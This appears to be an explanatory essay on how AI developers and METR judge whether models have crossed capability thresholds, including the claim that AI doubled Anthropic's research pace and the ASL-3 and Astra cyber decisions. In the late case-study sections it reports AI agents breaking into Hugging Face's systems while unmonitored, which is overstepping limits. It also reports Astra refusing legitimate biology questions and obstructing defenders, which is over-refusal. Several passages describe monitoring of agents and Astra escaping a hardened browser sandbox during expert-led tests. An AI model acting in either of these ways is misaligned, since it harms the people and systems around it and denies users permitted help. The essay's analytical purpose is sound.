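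Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear once a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls below a threshold. They still found this threshold when they used continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a third view, that the supposed new abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. So scoring explains many of the jumps but apparently not all, and researchers still disagree about the rest.

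Both sides of this dispute can be right about capability thresholds. If the threshold is completing all ten steps of making a weapon, the leap from 11% to 60% is real, because getting nine steps right and one wrong produces no weapon. But according to the 2023 reply, a developer who scored each step could have seen the leap coming. A tipping point in the training loss would give less warning, because the first developer to reach it would not know in advance where it was.

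### When every model passes

A benchmark is saturated once the strongest models score close to the maximum. This happened to MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. Scores on other tests rose faster. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

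A saturated test, one that almost every model passes, can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that models above the threshold pass a test 99% of the time and models below it pass 10% of the time. A failure is then 90 times as probable if the model is below the threshold, so it is strong evidence that the model has not crossed it. If models improve until those still below the threshold pass 98% of the time, a pass is about equally probable either way, and the developer learns almost nothing from running the test. Anthropic was in roughly this position with its tests of AI research ability by late 2025, and relied partly on a survey of its staff.

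METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it has a similar problem. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, there are too few failures to locate that point.

| Model and set of tasks | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
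|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, first set | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger set | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger set | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The first row comes from METR's (2026) note on the method's limits, and the last from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January METR raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, which made the range for Opus 4.5 much narrower. Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, and its range was as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before METR added the tasks. If a policy had set its threshold at 20 hours, Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the threshold to more than three times the threshold. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

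Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of expert work. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks that require judgement.

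The trend continued on tasks that a computer can mark. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the length of a "week-long" task is uncertain.

METR had treated the average time of the people who finished a task as exactly right. In a reanalysis later that month, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in those times, which made the confidence ranges 14% wider. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than it looks from the successful times alone. If all the human times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long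 or too short.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the trend is more reliable than the level. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 in the level would move the crossing of a 20-hour threshold more than four months earlier or later. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the slope. If it did, their quick times would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows.

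The judgement tasks produced very different results. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There was some progress on designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal reads this as promising but not yet usable.

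Neither rating can be placed on a scale of hours, and two points a year apart don't establish a rate. Such tasks are also few, and skilled staff have to spend time marking them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends in this kind of work to stay hard to establish. That is a serious gap for anyone watching Anthropic's threshold, because research depends on judgements such as which experiment to run next. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, published two weeks earlier, had to draw on other evidence.

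## How did Anthropic and METR judge whether AI had doubled the pace of research?

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR studied much of the same internal data on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Both put the pace at close to double its earlier rate, and doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Because the estimates were so near the threshold, the verdict depended on which past period they compared with, which models they counted, and how much of the change they credited to AI.

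Under the policy, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two, and if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. Anthropic would also cross the threshold by replacing all of its researchers with AI, but whether it had reached that point was not in dispute. Anthropic said its newest model did not seem close to that, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

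Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's productivity. Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and six days to run on the company's chips. If AI halves the programming time, the experiment takes six and a half days instead of seven, so a researcher who runs experiments one after another completes only about 8% more of them. The researcher could use the time saved to prepare more experiments, but those would compete for the same chips. Some progress also comes from training models with more computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster.

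### Just under two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on July 15. Anthropic had reworded the threshold since its previous risk report, so this was the first to apply the new wording. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the public version that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

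The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures for one leading indicator.

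In the policy's example, a year at double the pace means 81-fold growth in the effective scale of training. A year at 1.97 times the pace would mean 76-fold growth, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could reply that it expected the true figure to be lower than its estimate, but "less than two" covers 1.2 as well as 1.97, and readers of the public version could not tell how close the judgement had been.

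METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the line by July 15, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 35% can call it plausible and still lean against it. METR and Anthropic also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR describes the line as an "early warning threshold", so a crossing would call for more precautions without implying that the models were already dangerous.

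### METR's estimate for October

METR published its review of the risk report on November 5, together with a broader assessment of the pace of progress in October. For the assessment, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results, and the last column below converts each one into months.

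| Estimate | Times the earlier pace | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| Bottom of its 95% interval | 1.5 | 18 |
| Top of its 95% interval | 2.8 | 34 |
| Lowest result under other modelling choices | 1.1 | 13 |
| Highest result under other modelling choices | 2.9 | 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| *Anthropic's threshold* | *2* | *24* |

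The 95% interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, even though, as Brinsa explains, it covers only possible errors in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9.

That assumption matters so much because a capability index has no natural unit. Suppose models progress from easy tasks to medium ones in one year, and from medium to hard ones in the next. Whoever builds the index must decide how far apart to place the three levels. If the first gap is 10 points, the second might be 11 points under one reasonable assumption and 29 under another. The models have done the same things in both cases, but the pace of progress barely rises on the first scale and almost triples on the second. METR found that most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data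 about equally well, so the data couldn't settle which scale was right. The acceleration also depends on the scores of the newest models, which are the least certain because many of Anthropic's benchmarks were close to saturated.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, the lower figure is more accurate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Including those models would then distort the comparison, and the higher figure could be right.

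Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wrote that a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can check the index figures more easily than the conclusion.

### Which past counts as normal?

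The two baselines in Anthropic's policy are the expected pace of research without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace without such help. METR's comparison period may not match either. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes any later pace look faster.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post about METR's chart, puts the new trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year. Suppose, however, that Anthropic's fastest extended progress without AI had been 18 points a year. The new pace would then be only 1.6 times the baseline, and the company would need 36 points a year to cross the line.

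The estimated speedup could also be too low. Anthropic's researchers already had AI tools in 2025, and if these helped significantly, the old pace was faster than it would have been without AI. If the pace without AI would have been 13 points a year, the new pace is 2.2 times as fast. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, so both sides have to estimate it.

### Models the public had not seen

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in pace. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

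METR also had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. It dated them by the day most of the company's employees got access, which keeps longer waits before release from looking like slower progress. The newer unreleased models scored well above the old trend, which made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz writes that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The 1.7 figure came from an earlier system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

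A one-time jump combined with a faster pace is still possible. dprkay redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well. This is one reader's fit to a handful of points, so it is weak evidence for that particular slope. But it shows how a jump can make the pace appear to double for a year. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a slope 1.63 times as steep gives about 25. With a single jump of 4 points, the models would gain about 29 points that year, nearly double the old pace, but only about 25 the next.

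Progress in the year of the jump would come close to two years of earlier progress, but a one-off jump gives little reason to expect further acceleration, which the policy also requires. Results from more models would eventually show which account is right. If a new model came out every two months and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the trend line, it would typically take about seven models, or a little over a year, before the evidence favoured one slope over the other by ten to one.

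### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. The remaining possible causes included hiring, better ideas and AI. Brinsa recounts that one researcher said programming a single idea could once take up to two days, so staff left some experiments undone. The researcher credited AI with letting them test many more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

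METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. For AI to double the pace by itself, the total would have to reach 2.25, because 80% of the increase would then be 1. But the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Even if METR's guess of 80% is twice the true share, many people would call 40% substantial. Doubts about AI's share are therefore less likely to change the verdict than doubts about the baseline.

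### Twelve times faster at one's own work

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the most capable internal model made them. In October the average answer was about 12 times.

METR treated this as very loose evidence, just as it had treated an earlier staff survey. An average can hide a lot of disagreement. If eight people report a fourfold speed-up and two report 44-fold, the average is 12, though nobody gave a figure close to it. People who rely heavily on the model may also be more likely to vote.

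Records of work avoid that problem but can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how producing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa found that coding tools alone more than doubled output in every standard economic model tested. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. In a simple model where coding and all other work matter equally, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives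 2.8 times the output. If half of the code written now is padding, the amount of useful code has risen only fourfold and output doubles.

Neither the polls nor the code count measures how fast Anthropic's models improve, but both could be consistent with a doubled pace.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by roughly as much as the staff reported. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

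Her argument runs backwards from overall progress to the work of researchers:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra puts the necessary increase at about 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
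2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, because 4 is the square of 2 and 9 is the square of 3.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. After several months at the faster pace, researchers might need a speed-up of about 10 times just to maintain it.

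The policy's example gives the same result for the first step. Computing power still contributes only its usual factor of 3 to the 81-fold growth, so algorithms have to contribute the other factor of 27, or three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). The results below apply Cotra's first two steps to this example, with computing power for experiments held at its usual level.

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
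|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

So a twelvefold speed-up for researchers is consistent with a roughly twofold speed-up for the company. The third step also suggests how AI could account for most of the current acceleration without having started it. Hiring or a few good ideas might have raised the pace in late 2025, and AI might then have supplied the extra work needed to sustain it once the easiest improvements had been made.

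Cotra finds that her figure of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the 12 from the polls. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her figure depends heavily on the assumption that researchers' work and experiments matter equally. On that assumption, researchers need a ninefold speed-up to make algorithms improve three times as fast. They need only a fivefold speed-up if their work carries two thirds of the weight, but a 27-fold one if it carries one third. Cotra could have reconciled her model with almost any poll result in that range. Her argument also assumes the doubling, so it can show that the staff's reports are compatible with a doubling but can't confirm that one happened.

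Cotra concluded on November 6 that the policy's line seemed to have been crossed already. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast, and that AI was probably the main reason. The policy's remaining condition, that the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration, also has some support. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that, if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

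Her reading is reasonable if "double" means "about double" and METR's comparison period is an acceptable baseline. A stricter reader could say that 1.9 is below 2 and that METR did not compare October's pace with the fastest extended pace Anthropic had achieved without AI. Both readings are consistent with METR's measurements.

### One prospectus in three versions

Anthropic changed its own position within about two weeks. Zinner compares the three versions of the prospectus that it filed in that time.

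On October 26, Anthropic warned only that a crossing of the threshold might be recognised late. On November 2, it added that late recognition had happened before and that a crossing might be imminent. On November 10, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, and it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic said it had made the determination because of its expectations for future models and for its overall pace of progress, not because of its observations of current models. In a system card dated the day before, it said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

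The officials responsible for the determination had no precise measurement of the speedup. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote in response to METR's assessment that many of its conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the underlying data.

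The words "or expect" let the company act before that uncertainty is resolved, which is sensible if the precautions take time to put in place. But Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without a date or a number, no later result could clearly prove the forecast wrong. Outsiders could have checked a statement such as "we give an 80% chance that progress in the year to June 2027 will be at least double the baseline" the following summer.

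It is also hard to tell which way Anthropic's interests might have biased its judgement. Declaring that the threshold has been crossed invites scrutiny and obliges Anthropic to respond. But rapid progress can appeal to investors, and a company that sells shares has legal reasons to disclose known risks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing to go public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the whole industry to slow down.

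### Why nobody could give a date

By November, Anthropic and METR agreed that progress had become much faster since late 2025, that the increase was close to a doubling, and that AI was responsible for a good part of it. They still could not say when Anthropic had crossed the threshold, or whether it had done so by July 15.

One reason is that the policy defines double the rate as two years of earlier progress "in one year" but leaves open which year to use. Suppose the pace jumped to 2.2 times normal in mid-October 2025 and stayed there. The twelve months up to July 15, 2026 would then include nine months at the new pace and three at the old one, for an average of only 1.9. Someone who looked at the current pace would say that Anthropic crossed the line in October 2025, while someone who insisted on a full year of observed progress would say that it had not yet crossed it in July 2026. Someone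 who relied on expectations would choose the day the company began to forecast a doubling, which outsiders don't know.

If the pace rose gradually, the date it doubled would be uncertain even with a clear definition. Suppose the pace started at the normal level in October 2025 and rose by a tenth of that level each month, reaching double in August 2026. If the measurements were too high by 0.3, the company would think it had crossed the threshold in May, and if they were too low by 0.3, it would think so in November. An error of 0.3 is smaller than the distance from METR's estimate of 1.9 to either end of its 95% interval.

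## How sure should one be before acting as if a threshold has been crossed?

When Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, it relied on a forecast and was still assessing the data. Whether that was too early depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on how likely Anthropic was to be right. Taking unnecessary precautions wastes a company's time and money, but omitting necessary ones may let people come to serious harm. If the second mistake is much worse, it makes sense to act long before anyone is sure.

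### The rule

Suppose a developer can either take a set of precautions or carry on without them, and puts the probability that its model has crossed a threshold at *p*. Write *F* for the cost of a false alarm, which is what the precautions cost when the model hasn't crossed. Write *M* for the cost of a miss, which is the harm that the precautions would have prevented, less what they would have cost. A correct decision counts as zero. On average,

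- acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F*;
- not acting costs *p* × *M*.

Acting is therefore cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 1/51, or about 2%. If a developer in that second position thinks there is a 5% chance of a crossing, and *F* is 1, the expected harm is 0.95 from acting and 2.5 from not acting. The developer should act, although 19 out of 20 such decisions will turn out to be false alarms.

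Nobody knows exactly how much worse it is to miss a crossing than to act on a false alarm, but a rough figure is often enough. If missing a crossing is 25 times as bad, a developer should act when the chance of a crossing is above 3.8%. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should act above 1%. A developer that puts the chance at 10% should act if missing a crossing is more than 9 times as bad.

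The size of a possible disaster can't justify a useless precaution, because *M* includes only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If a disaster would be 200 times as bad as taking the precautions, but they would prevent it only a quarter of the time, the ratio is about 50 to 1.

The same arithmetic shows how much evidence a developer needs before it can safely do nothing. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and the 2% bar means odds of 1 to 50. To lower the odds that far, the developer needs test results that are at least 5.6 times as likely if the model hasn't crossed the threshold as if it has. This is the reasoning behind a rule-out standard, which treats a threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows that it wasn't. If the two mistakes were equally bad, a 10% chance would already be low enough for the developer to do nothing.

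### Waiting for another test

A developer can also put off the decision and run another test. Suppose that a year of needless precautions does 1 unit of harm, a year without necessary ones does 50, and both harms build up evenly over the year. There is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. A test takes a month and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model has crossed. A positive result would raise the chance to 50%, and a negative one would lower it to 1.2%, which is below the roughly 2% needed to justify precautions.

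| Plan for the year | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never take precautions | 5.00 |
| Wait for the test without precautions, then follow its result | 0.96 |
| Take precautions all year and skip the test | 0.90 |
| Take precautions now, run the test, and drop them if it is negative | 0.62 |

The developer should take the precautions first and test the model while they are in place, because the loss from a month without precautions is greater than the saving from the test.

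That conclusion depends on the developer being able to drop the precautions later. If it pays their full cost on the first day, as it might by cancelling a product, the probability of a crossing that justifies acting before the test rises from 2% to about 9%. At a 5% probability, the developer would do better to wait for the test.

A test also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. With a test that is right only 60% of the time, a negative result would leave the chance that the threshold has been crossed at 6.9%. The developer would keep its precautions whatever the result, so it would gain nothing by running the test.

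### Should scientists set the bar?

The rule requires someone to decide how bad each mistake would be, which is a moral question as well as a technical one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid such decisions. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be far more confident that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

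Three years later Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists need only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and that other people can decide what to do. One finding may also bear on many decisions, and the consequences of error differ for each, so no single level of confidence could suit them all. On this view, a safety team that sees a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold should report that probability, and executives or regulators should choose the response.

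Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the claim that the probability is 10%, and has decided that the evidence for it is good enough. That is true, but it weakens Jeffrey's proposal only a little. The scientist can report a range, and if the bar for acting is 2%, the decision is the same whether the right number is 8% or 12%.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived the argument in 2000 under the name "inductive risk", found a harder problem, which is that values can enter before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers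 less likely. As *Inductive Risk* summarises the position, the practical consequences of error should influence the standard of evidence.

AI testers face the same choice when a model refuses to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 60 questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, with a warning line of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but its score rises to 90%, above the line, if refusals count as correct because it may be able to answer the questions it refuses. OpenAI published both scores and relied on the higher one, which is the right choice if missing a crossed threshold is a worse mistake than a false alarm. Publishing both also preserves most of what Jeffrey wanted, since readers who weigh those mistakes differently can use the lower score.

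### Claude Opus 4: close enough to worry

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said its policy required the stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

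In its system card for the model, Anthropic distinguished rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test is too weak to have crossed the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed it, so it is harder to pass and usually much harder to run. The model's results on the biological tests were mixed.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|
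| Planning to obtain a biological weapon, compared with people who had only the internet | 2.53 times their score | Up to 2.8 is acceptable, 5 or more is a significant added risk |
| Long virology task 1, with five attempts | 83% | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in |
| Long virology task 2, with five attempts | 72% | The same |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
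| Designing viable virus DNA that evades screening | Failed | Success with at least one virus |

The planning result was on the acceptable side of its line, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out a crossing. That was reasonable because the trial was small, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Average scores were 63% with the model and 25% without it, each plus or minus 13 points. If the true scores were 76% and 12%, the model would have improved performance more than sixfold. The upper line, a fivefold improvement, made little sense in this trial because it would have required a score of 125%.

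Ho and Berg, of Epoch AI, asked whether tests like these measure the real risk at all. Anthropic shared some of that doubt. It didn't know how much practical laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and everyone in the trial made at least one critical mistake.

The company could act quickly because it had started preparing the safeguards before it knew it would need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts that it decided to do this after releasing its previous model. It wanted time to improve the safeguards, and it noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. The report also leaves open a return to the weaker safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need the stronger ones.

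### ChatGPT agent: many small steps

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a public post that releasing the model without the safeguards for that level would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

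The test results alone hardly required the decision. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat earlier models but scored below the median expert's 42%. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than its predecessors, although all of them beat the human average of 40%. The clearest gain was on ten very hard questions, chosen by the biosecurity group SecureBio, that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could considerably help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that might set a would-be attacker back by months.

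OpenAI argued mainly from the trend. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of small improvements can take a model past a threshold even if no single one looks important. A developer that only asks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last might never conclude that a threshold has been crossed. In discussing one of its biology tests, Anthropic had similarly warned that gradual change can make a crossing hard to notice.

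OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same label the following month, again without definitive evidence. Nearly 14 months after ChatGPT agent, it was still treating Astra as High in biology only as a precaution. Nobody has yet established whether the original decision was a false alarm.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI made two statements about Astra's hacking abilities, 25 days apart, and its threshold for Critical did not change between them. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

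OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, with a few days of preliminary test results and some expert assessments. It tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI also planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

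On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra met the threshold, citing a different kind of evidence than before. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of building exploits, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

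In August OpenAI inferred from high scores that Astra might be able to do such things, and by September its experts had seen it do them. A working attack on a real, well-defended system is much stronger evidence than a high score on a multiple-choice test, though a strict reader could object that one browser and one operating system are not "many".

The September statement changed OpenAI's claims more than its actions, since the main precautions were already in place. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, having judged its safeguards sufficient.

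OpenAI had recently seen what can happen when a developer misses a dangerous capability. Weeks earlier, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

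None of the three initial declarations included a probability. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 3% chance or a 40% chance. By the rule above, either would justify an easy precaution, but only a 40% chance would justify a moderately burdensome one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies responded too strongly or too weakly.

### What a false alarm costs

Some of the downsides of acting are easy to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the chance of a crossing is 2%, the monitoring is worthwhile when a miss would cost more than about ten times the computing bill for the work. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Those delays can't be attributed entirely to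 a possible false alarm about Astra, because the breach at Hugging Face was also a reason for them.

Precautions also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, even though OpenAI saw sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. If a model has not crossed the threshold, defenders lose its help with no benefit in return.

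Such caution may already be hindering biologists. One of OpenAI's tests has 156 questions about procedures that scientists have used in their own laboratories. The gap between Astra's two scores implies that it refused, or only partly answered, about 15% of them. Whether this caution is wasteful depends on how much Astra could help a novice make a weapon, which is still unsettled.

A company that raises alarms can also lose credibility. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse. In August two graduate students published a replica of the full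 model, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 wasn't necessarily a bad one, even though it looks like a false alarm in hindsight. The delay lasted nine months and OpenAI could end it at any time, so even a small chance of serious misuse might have justified it. But people remember the outcome rather than the odds, and critics of later warnings have often brought up GPT-2.

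Loss of credibility belongs in *F*, the harm from a false alarm. If it doubles *F*, the probability that justifies acting rises from 2% to 3.8%, which would rarely change the decision. But a company that acts at such low probabilities will usually turn out to have acted unnecessarily. It should say so beforehand, because if it announces a 5% chance and nothing happens, nobody can fairly say it was wrong.

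### Moving the line

Because crossing a threshold is expensive, a company has a reason to redefine the threshold when a model gets near it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects this of every leading developer. He predicts that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed. But he thinks they should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems not to matter, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always be able to find a reason why the crossing doesn't count.

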